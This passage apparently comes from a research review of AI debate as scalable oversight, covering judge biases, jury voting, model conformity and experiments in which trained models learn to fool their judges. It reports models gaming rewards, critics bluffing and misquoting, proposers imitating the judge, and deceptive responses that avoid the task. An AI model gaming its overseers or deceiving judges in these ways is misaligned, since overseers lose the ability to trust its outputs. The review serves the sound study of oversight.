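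Deferring to two honest and more capable models may be the best strategy available to a judge this weak. Jiang and colleagues assume the models are honest and note that the protocol is vulnerable if they are not. A dishonest model would only have to persuade the other model, not the judge, because the judge almost never overrules an answer on which both models agree.

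## What besides the truth sways a judge's verdict?

Random mistakes by a judge only add noise to a model's reward, but if the mistakes are biased, for example towards whoever sounds more expert, the model can learn to exploit them. In a 2025 research agenda for the Alignment Project, a fund from the UK's AI Security Institute, Irving calls such biased mistakes *systematic human error* and attributes them to people's prior beliefs, limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots; model judges also have their own biases.

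### The same case in a different style

Debate should offer some protection against a persuasive style, because an opponent can point out that a speech is mostly jargon. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how much style affects people's verdicts, using four detective stories that the judges had not read. One model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent character whom readers of the story had suspected most. Both debaters described the case, argued and then replied to each other, and neither could invent evidence.

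The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and reply using either anchoring, logical fallacies, technical language that added nothing, or extra length. Anchoring exploits people's tendency to judge everything by what they heard first. Each of the 369 judges read one debate, either original or rewritten, and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an evenly balanced case, a side would win about 59 per cent of verdicts if only its speeches were rewritten.

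| Device | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single device had a statistically significant effect, since only a fraction of the judges saw each one, and the four did not detectably differ in strength. The figure for extra length is also hard to interpret, because the longer speeches contained an additional reason.

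Before showing the rewritten debates to people, Liu and colleagues had six language models judge each one. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Unscreened speeches would probably have had a smaller effect. But training a debater on a judge's verdicts also favours speeches that persuade the judge, so screened speeches may be the more realistic test.

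To change only one thing at a time, the researchers kept the opponent's speeches as they were in the original debate, so the opponent never responded to the rewriting. Nobody told the judge that an argument was circular or that a technical term was empty. The result is good evidence that style sways people when the opponent doesn't challenge it, but weaker evidence that the effect would survive an opponent who did.

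The judges also found these cases very hard. They were right about half the time overall, whereas people judging debates about hidden stories were right 84 per cent of the time in Michael and colleagues' study and 88 per cent in Khan and colleagues'. Someone who can't decide on the evidence has little to go on except presentation. Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, but better judges may simply have been more likely to look for it.

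Noticing the rewriting seems to reduce its effect. The 88 people who correctly identified the biased side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But that debater always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the two stories where they spoke first may just have been easier.

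Explanations may not need persuasive rhetoric to mislead model judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compares 41 kinds of explanation, each rated for how much persuasive rhetoric it contained, such as flattery or appeals to authority. The ratings had almost no correlation with how much the explanations misled judges on questions about images.

### What the judge already believed

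Recchia and colleagues' participants may have favoured evidence for an answer because a model had just endorsed that answer. Carro and colleagues studied beliefs that judges already hold. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments. On each topic, one mistaken general belief makes all the false statements more plausible. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will more readily believe the false statement that American policy in the 1970s funded exploratory research into supersonic flight than the true statement that it restricted an existing market.

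Debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, a net gain of about 15 people out of roughly 90, while consultancy brought no gain. But a debate might correct one answer without changing the general belief behind it. To test this, Carro and colleagues had another group read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. This group was right 58.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as the group that answered the debated question, and the researchers conclude that the benefit appears to transfer. The evidence for this is weak because the group's accuracy was not significantly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the true difference between the two groups could be more than ten points in either direction.

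*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which many people have strong views, unlike the obscure ones Carro and colleagues chose. The judges held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 per cent. Judges with mainstream beliefs improved by up to 15.2 per cent on the COVID-19 claims, while sceptical judges who had started out wrong improved by 4.7 per cent. Debate thus moved people towards the truth even against strong beliefs, but it helped most when their beliefs already favoured the truth.

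Model judges were less consistent. The table shows how often Carro and colleagues' model judges chose the true statement when the researchers had not assigned them a belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
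| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after both debate and consultancy, but only the fall after consultancy, from 84 to 77 per cent, was significant. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model in the table, went from answering most questions correctly to roughly chance accuracy.

Unlike the people, the models already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate, and every debate presented them with a well-argued case for a false answer.

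For a closer comparison, the researchers told half the model judges to hold the true general belief about a topic and half the false one, which lowered accuracy before the debate to about 50 per cent. The debate then significantly improved the accuracy of two of the five commercial models, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50 to 60 per cent and GPT-4o from 54 to 61. These gains are not far below the human one, so the title of Carro and colleagues' paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is too sweeping.

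Claude Sonnet 4 mostly became more settled in its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent with the true belief and fell from 13 to 8 per cent with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 4 to 20 per cent. But these changes may have little to do with persuasion. The models had instructions both to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, and each model may have weighed these instructions differently.

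### Why might a jury help?

If one judge has a leaning, a group of judges with different leanings might outvote it. Suppose that each of three judges is right with probability *p* and that their mistakes are independent. Then

probability that the majority is right = 3p² − 2p³

Adding judges to a majority vote strengthens whichever way they already lean. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is right 65 per cent of the time, and a vote of seven 71 per cent. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, those figures drop to 35 and 29 per cent.

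Systematic error is a problem for juries because a judge who is usually right can still be usually wrong on particular questions, and a debater may be able to find them. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argued that a diverse jury might prevent this. Voudouris and colleagues also hold that a jury must withstand the worst claims a debater can steer it towards, not just perform well on average.

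Suppose that three judges decide by majority vote, that each errs on a fixed tenth of all claims, and that a dishonest debater can steer the dispute to any claim it likes. If the judges are copies of one another, they all err on the same tenth, and the debater can fool all three by picking a claim from it. If their errors are independent, at least two of them err on only about 2.8 per cent of claims, but a debater that can find one of those claims still wins. Majority voting defeats this debater only if no two judges err on the same claim.

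Language models often make the same errors. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), the best single judge among 16 small models judged whether a solution was correct with 89.55 per cent accuracy. *SLMJury* also tested every jury of three from the top five judges, and the best jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate. Three judges with independent errors and 89 per cent accuracy would have reached about 97 per cent. These judges could also see a reference answer, so their task was much easier than supervising a stronger model.

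When judges give scores instead of votes, the verdict also depends on how the scores are combined. *RoPoLL* (2026) proves that a single corrupted judge can shift a plain average by any amount, while a more robust average tolerates corruption in up to half the jury. The robust average protects against a few bad judges but not against a bias that most of the jury shares.

### Voting and discussion

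Irving's agenda listed several ways of combining human judgments as open questions: pooling them, giving confident judges more weight, and letting judges talk before they decide. Carro and colleagues tested all of these on their debates. Groups using unweighted votes were right 43.1 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 62.5 per cent after. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the highest of any method they tried. Both gains were significant.

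Most of this improvement came from the debates, not from voting. The researchers formed the voting groups by regrouping people from their other experiments, whose individual verdicts after the debate were already right 61 per cent of the time. An ordinary vote therefore added only a point or two, and a weighted vote about four. Before the debate, when individuals were right slightly less than half the time, voting lowered accuracy, as the formula above predicts.

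Discussion did not help people further. In groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator, accuracy was 63.0 per cent after the debate and 62.2 per cent after the discussion. When one person instead deliberated with two language models, each arguing for one of the statements, accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

For model judges, no form of voting produced a significant gain, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The design left little room for a gain, because the researchers gave most judges the true general belief in half the panels and the false one in the other half. A panel that kept to its starting position would therefore be right about half the time. The experiment is more informative about which judges changed their minds.

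Requiring panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent during the discussion. Most of the loss came from panels in which the majority held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 93 to 82 per cent. Diverse panels of seven, by contrast, improved from 58 to 64 per cent. Their members were different models playing people of different backgrounds, so either the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds could explain the improvement.

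### When does a correct minority give way?

A discussion can improve on a vote only if a judge who is right but outnumbered persuades the others. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25 per cent of the time, and judges in the majority 8 per cent. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent.

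Correct minorities in these panels abandoned the right answer in 26 per cent of cases, while mistaken minorities adopted it in 18 per cent, even though the correct minorities had been more confident. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern, with 19 per cent of correct minorities giving way and 26 per cent of mistaken ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that falsehoods may be more persuasive when all the judges are alike, which would undermine the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But after they accounted for confidence, the difference between correct and mistaken minorities in the three-judge panels was not significant. The judges given a false belief may also simply have held on to it more firmly.

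A correct minority is less likely to prevail in a larger group. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared groups of three and seven models. In the larger groups, the share of cases in which a correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority fell from 7.9 to 2.5 per cent, while the share in which the group overrode a correct minority rose from 11.4 to 17.7 per cent.

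People find it much easier to resist a mistaken group if one other person also dissents. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) looked for the same effect by surrounding a model with seven others and varying how many of them sided with it against a wrong answer. Large models went along with the wrong answer 7.1 per cent of the time with no ally, and less often with each ally added. The smallest models did so 27.8 per cent of the time with no ally and 29.2 per cent with one. They seemed to respond to the vote count, giving up the wrong answer only when its supporters were close to being outnumbered.

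Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers over several rounds, either after reading what the others had written or alone. Discussion made the majority answer about one percentage point more accurate than a vote taken at the start. But compared with reconsidering alone, it also raised the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 points. Groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases.

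Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters. If ρ is the correlation between the three models' being right or wrong, then

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three models count as three effective voters if they err independently, but as only one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the models initially disagreed, twelve rounds of discussion left between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 when the models reconsidered alone.

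Much of this conformity seems to need no argument. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that one round of discussion removed nearly all disagreement, and that every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round. According to its controls, most of the lost disagreement was due to reconsidering the question and seeing the other models' answers, and only a little to the full discussion. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that most of the conformity remained when a bare statement of the answer was inserted with no source named.

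These results favour collecting verdicts before judges see one another's. In the experiment on unanimity, an extra vote to check the decision corrected errors when the researchers held it before the discussion, but had no effect afterwards. Separate votes still can't help when most judges are wrong. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a method that examines the models' reasoning instead of counting their answers. On problems where only a minority was right, the method found the correct answer 65 per cent of the time on a school mathematics test and 82 per cent on a set of competition problems, while majority voting by definition finds none. It also kept more than 90 per cent of the answers that the majority had got right. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) has models take turns writing a single solution, so that a minority can correct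 an error before the others build on it. Mathematics suits both methods because a reader can often check one step separately from the rest.

### The listener matters more than the speaker

The models in these groups are both speakers and listeners, so it is hard to tell whether a changed answer reflects a persuasive speaker or a suggestible listener. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects. A model first labelled a short text, for example as sarcastic or literal. It then read another model's opposite label and explanation, and chose again. The researchers repeated each step ten times and measured how much more likely the listener became to give the other model's answer. If a listener never called a text sarcastic at first, but did so seven times out of ten after reading the other model's answer, the score would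 be 0.7. The score runs from 0 to 1, and most pairs of models scored above 0.5 after this single exchange.

A listener's susceptibility is its average score across speakers, and a speaker's persuasiveness is its average score across listeners. Among the largest models from four developers, susceptibility varied about twice as much as persuasiveness (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10). On sarcasm, one listener scored 0.28 and another 0.89. The choice of listener therefore affected the outcome more than the choice of speaker. Similarly, the debates on TruthfulQA depended on the judge's ability and hardly at all on the debaters'.

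How a judge behaves when working alone is a poor guide to how easily it can be swayed. The models that gave the most consistent answers alone tended to be the easiest to sway. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was the most susceptible, although alone it had labelled nearly every text the same way all ten times. In two of the three model families tested, small models swayed large ones about as well as large ones swayed small ones. In 7 to 15 per cent of exchanges, depending on the task, persuasion backfired and the listener became surer of its first answer.

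A listener can respond very differently when it sees its own earlier answer. One Qwen model scored 0.13 when it could see its first answer and explanation and 0.76 when the researchers removed them, though a Llama model's score did not change. Similarly, Batra and colleagues found that another model's message pulled the reader much more strongly towards its conclusion when they relabelled it as the reader's own. Asking a model judge for an opinion before a debate, as Carro and colleagues do, could therefore make some judges harder to persuade if that opinion stays in view.

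Listeners also responded to what they were told about the speaker. Batra and colleagues described the writer of a message as either a professor or a member of the public, with a good, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The record mattered more than the title for all three models tested, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a writer who was not described at all. Giving weight to a good record is sensible, but it is still deference, and it gives a model that is usually right more influence when it is wrong.

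The same experiments cast doubt on the reasoning that judges write. Batra and colleagues made each model answer as soon as it had read the others' messages, before it could write any reasoning. Of the answers that changed in discussion, between 49 and 65 per cent had already changed by then, compared with 13 to 35 per cent when models reconsidered alone. Many of the explanations that followed may therefore have justified a decision the model had already made. This could also explain why Elasky and colleagues' judges did so much worse when the critic was wrong, even though they appeared to check nearly every argument.

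Being easy to sway sometimes helps, since the other model may be right. In Laustsen and colleagues' experiment, hearing from another model mostly improved accuracy on the hardest task, sarcasm, and generally reduced it on the easiest, deciding whether a statement was positive or negative. Nobody had trained these models to persuade, and models with that training might differ from one another much more.

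## What happens when models are trained to convince the judge?

A one-off test measures how often a judge errs on the answers a model gives at the time, but training changes those answers. Suppose a judge accepts 20 per cent of ordinary wrong answers and 90 per cent of wrong answers written in a confident style, which the model uses for 2 per cent of its wrong answers. A test would find that the judge accepts about 21 per cent of wrong answers overall. But each time the judge approves a wrong answer in the confident style, training makes that style more common. If the model ends up using it for every wrong answer, the judge will accept 90 per cent of them, even though the judge itself has not changed.

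This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit that source's flaws unless something in the training prevents it. A critic that learns alongside the model might prevent this by pointing out new tricks as they appear.

### Were people misled after feedback training?

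Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with human judges. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model predicting the ratings. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about QuALITY stories and another to write programs. They rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

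Training barely improved the outputs, but people accepted more of the wrong ones. On the story questions, the false acceptance rate rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. On programs, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. Faulty programs written after training were harder to read and could pass every test a reviewer thought of. An employee who tries a route program on a few small examples could be misled in the same way.

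However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one experiment and found no support for the original claims, though they acknowledge that their evidence is not comprehensive. The 2024 results therefore illustrate how training could lead models to mislead people, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training does.

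### Training debaters on assigned answers

Arnesen and colleagues trained small Llama models to debate about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. They rewarded each speech according to the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first trained on people's verdicts because the standard version agreed with consultants 72 per cent of the time. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but consultancy training did not.

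To find out why debate did better, the researchers compared four ways of presenting the arguments.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The judge was nine points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one consultant, and hearing both sides accounts for seven of those points. Replies seem to have mattered little, since the judge was equally accurate after debates with only opening speeches. Earlier in the project, NYU's Alignment Research Group also found that accuracy rose with the models' skill whether or not they had trained against an opponent, as long as the judge considered both sides.

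But having an opponent did affect what the models learned. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. Debaters that won more often with the trained judge also won more often with a different one, GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned the quirks of a single judge.

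Because the researchers assigned the answers, their training could improve the arguments but not the answers.

### Rewarding solutions that survive a critic

In their August 2026 experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to produce better answers to problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team kept unchanged. It could solve about 67 per cent of the test problems by itself. The larger model began slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

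Each training debate had four steps:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes on whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

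The team compared this with single-player training, in which the judge reads the solution without a critique, and with training on the ground truth. In the first two versions, the team used the ground truth only to measure the results. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge, solution and critique | 74.7% |
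| Ground truth | 77.3% |

Debate's share of the possible improvement is its gain over single-player training divided by the gain from using the ground truth:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is sensitive to small errors. It would have been 24 per cent if debate's peak had been one point lower. The team pooled three single-player runs and four debate runs, but had only one run with the ground truth. They calculated a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

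The results after the peak matter more, because a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked on a task without known answers, and so needs a method that still works if they train for too long. In single-player training, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. The judge's MCC, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, declined steadily. Under debate, MCC held up for far longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

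Debate training was also slower, because the team made each adjustment to the model a quarter of the usual size and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. The slower training alone could have delayed judge hacking. But when the team matched earlier and later versions of the proposer and critic against each other, neither was clearly improving after about 40 per cent of the training, and accuracy still held up after that point.

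In single-player training, the model began adding comments to its solutions that imitated other participants, including the judge. Almost every solution contained such comments by 60 per cent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposers in debates did not develop these habits, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

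These tricks may carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained with ground-truth rewards earned much less reward on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap was far smaller for the model rewarded by a judge. The team tentatively suggests that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of problems, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could give the model a habit that it uses on every problem.

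Other changes to single-player training did not prevent hacking. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred sped up the hacking. Requiring short numbered steps, which should have made solutions easier to check, lowered peak accuracy and eventually made the hacking worse.

The team also told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak under each protocol. This was a mild test, because a model may abandon an instruction more readily than an aim it learned in training. Debate also depends on the two sides competing, and they could fool the judge together if they were already cooperating against it.

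### Can another speech make up for a weaker judge?

To see whether debate would help a less capable judge more, the DeepMind team stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, single-player training led to hacking very quickly. Adding a critique slowed the hacking, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary experiments, a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge, probably because one critique was already enough to keep its verdicts reliable.

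Critics facing the weakened judge often bluffed, for example by misquoting the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Proposers used the extra speech to respond with emphatic formatting and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading a rebuttal, and the proposers' solutions improved.

A further experiment suggests that the judge was the bottleneck. A critic trained on the ground truth learned to say fairly well whether solutions were right. But when the team instead rewarded the critic for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict, progress was slow. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic for the critic to learn from.

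### Why did the critics need a word limit?

A proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any critique, while a critic can tailor its attack to the solution. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, long-winded critics won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. If a judge rejects everything, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the proposer has nothing to learn from.

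The team restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a critique went over the limit. The critics could still reason privately at any length. Training went similarly under all three limits, although critics with the 150-word limit were more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

The limit did not make the critics honest. Their standard instructions told them to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often did. By the end they rarely did, because they received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. Critics told to attack every solution ended up behaving the same way.

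Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some dishonesty because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They are less comfortable with their critics' winning tactics, which included writing in capital letters and demanding that the judge reject the solution. A word limit curbs this behaviour but may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. The team thinks that, with current models, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters.

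### A similar experiment in which the judge got worse

Another team trained debaters on competition mathematics in 2026, using a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and a weaker Llama judge with 8 billion. The solutions became more accurate under every protocol. With the weaker judge, debate did better than single-player training but not as well as training on the ground truth.

However, the judge became less reliable. In debates with four speeches, its verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. A more capable judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly.

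Solutions can improve even while the judge gets worse. Suppose a judge accepts 10 per cent of correct solutions and 2 per cent of wrong ones. It rejects nearly everything, but a correct solution still earns five times as much reward on average, so training continues to favour correct solutions. Training stops favouring them if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate.

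The two teams explain the judge's decline differently. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team points out that the Qwen model could already solve and judge most of its problems before training. They think this is why the other team handicapped the model by limiting how much it could write while reasoning. The DeepMind model had harder problems and still needed to learn to solve them and to criticise solutions.

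The other team blames the rules of the debate. Its critic earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, got no reward for honesty, and spoke last. The team expects similar behaviour with other models and tasks. It suggests penalising critics for spurious objections, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

These rules can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind critics had the same incentive and, in the main experiment, also spoke last. Those critics overwhelmed the judge too, until the team limited their speeches to 150 words. Speeches in the other experiment could run to 768 tokens, or more than 500 words, so the length limit may account for much of the difference. Changing only that limit would test this directly. The other team's main results also come from a single run of each protocol, and that team had put more work into the instructions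 for debate than into those for single-player training.

### Imitating training by choosing the best draft

Training runs are expensive, and small changes to the rules can alter the outcome. So in July 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, imitated training by selecting the drafts that did best with the judge, a method called *best-of-N*.

For each question, the researchers collected 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution. Suppose they rank the solutions by the judge's score, from 1 for the lowest to 50 for the highest. If they draw *n* solutions at random, allowing repeats, and keep the best, the chance of keeping the solution with rank *k* is

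probability = (k / 50)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / 50)ⁿ

When *n* is 1, every solution has a 2 per cent chance of being selected, but when *n* is 10, the top solution has an 18 per cent chance and the bottom one almost none. A larger *n* therefore corresponds to stronger training. The researchers selected critiques in the same way, favouring those that most reduced the judge's score, so they could strengthen the proposer and the critic separately.

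The main tests used 28 questions, only ten of them on coding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters, and a weaker Qwen model judged. On the coding questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone increased the judge's approval but reduced accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. These gains were larger than those from letting the proposer think longer. But on a set of abstract puzzles, selecting by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and on formal mathematical proofs, adding a rebuttal reduced accuracy.

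Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference on average. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind team's preliminary finding that critics that did not learn alongside the proposer were no better than no critic. But choosing among a few drafts is much weaker than training, so it may not have pushed the proposers far enough to exploit an unchanging critic. The method also treats each question separately, so a trick that works on one question can't spread to others. Arcadia Alignment considers it an open question whether training the critic helps, and ten coding questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

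Stronger critiques did help on five of the coding questions, where they were better at producing a numerical counterexample. But a persuasive counterexample was not always correct. One program was supposed to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. According to a stronger critique, the program's formula gave 6 for three points in a line, starting from the middle, when the correct answer was 4. The judge's confidence in the program was zero after this critique and 59 per cent after a weaker one. The correct answer is 5, because the first move always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average. The critique led the judge to the right verdict through a faulty calculation. The judge had to answer in one word, without reasoning first, so it had little chance to notice the error.

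### The judge's ability and the gap

Weakening a judge also widens the gap in ability between it and the proposer, so the DeepMind experiment can't show whether the judge's lower ability or the wider gap speeds up hacking. Wang tried to separate the two effects by training two small Qwen models on school mathematics with several judges. In most of the 12 pairings, the judge was the larger model. If the gap is what matters, a judge with a bigger lead over the model should be harder to fool.

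Two comparisons that Wang had specified in advance had the opposite result. In one, a judge with 3 billion parameters had a larger lead over its model than a 7-billion judge had over a different model, but it reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 in less than a third as many training steps. Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to end up with lower fooled fractions (rank correlation −0.69, 95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14). The gap correlated more weakly with the fooled fraction, at −0.30.

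Twelve pairings are too few to establish that ability matters more than the gap. Only one judge was smaller than the model it assessed, and that judge could solve the problems about as well as the model. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about judges clearly weaker than the model.

Late in training, even the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76 and 99 per cent. A judge's size was a useful guide to its reliability only among models from the same developer. Three judges had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but their final fooled fractions were 0.37 for the Qwen model, 0.67 for the Llama model and 0.85 for the OLMo model.

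Wang also repeated the training with the ground truth as the reward. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, which suggests that the judges' errors had limited its improvement. The smaller model did not detectably improve even with the ground truth, so those errors can't fully explain its lack of progress. But when it was trained with the weakest judge, its accuracy fell from 33 to 2 per cent.

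### Do judges that reason first resist better?

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) compared judges that scored responses immediately with judges that reasoned first. The tasks were general requests with no single right answer, so the researchers used scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, then used the judges to train other models.

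Models quickly learned to exploit the judges that scored immediately. Those judges gave them higher and higher scores, while the scores they got from the larger model fell. The judges that reasoned seemed much better, since models trained on their scores also got very high scores from the larger model. Testing the judges before training would have revealed little of this difference, because both kinds agreed with the larger model to a fairly similar degree.

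The high scores came from another form of hacking. The models had learned to give deceptive responses that avoided the task and fooled the larger model too. These responses also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing about 90 per cent of the time.

This result complicates a suggestion by Brown-Cohen and Kenton for studying debate on tasks without known answers. They propose using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of the ground truth. Such a judge could mistake successful hacking for real improvement.

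### When the judge answers first

A model can also learn to exploit its own judgment. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen models on their own verdicts about their answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers that the main model approved rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. Approval did not become inflated in a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead.

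Accuracy was low because Zhou had prevented the model from reasoning before it answered, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. If *a* is the share of right answers, the amount by which approval exceeds accuracy is

excess approval = (1 − a) × false acceptance rate − a × false rejection rate

The excess can't be larger than 1 − *a*, where *a* is the share of answers that are right, and it reaches that limit if the judge accepts everything. When 21 per cent of answers were right, the limit was 79 percentage points, and the actual excess reached 74. When the model could reason step by step and got 84 per cent right, the excess was only 9 points, which is another sign that the danger is greatest on hard questions.

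The new wrong answers also fooled judges from other developers. Zhou tested a panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed. The panel accepted 44 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 55 per cent afterwards. Training on the panel's verdicts did not solve the problem either.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the model's cut the false acceptance rate from 72 to 1 per cent, and the rate stayed at zero when Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward. If a judge works independently and accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the problems the model gets wrong.

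Zhou's judge could solve about 93 per cent of the relevant problems on its own. A judge that needs a stronger model's help would solve far fewer, and would reject correct solutions whenever its own answer was wrong. The method relies on the judge answering the question itself, so it offers little protection on questions the judge can't answer alone.

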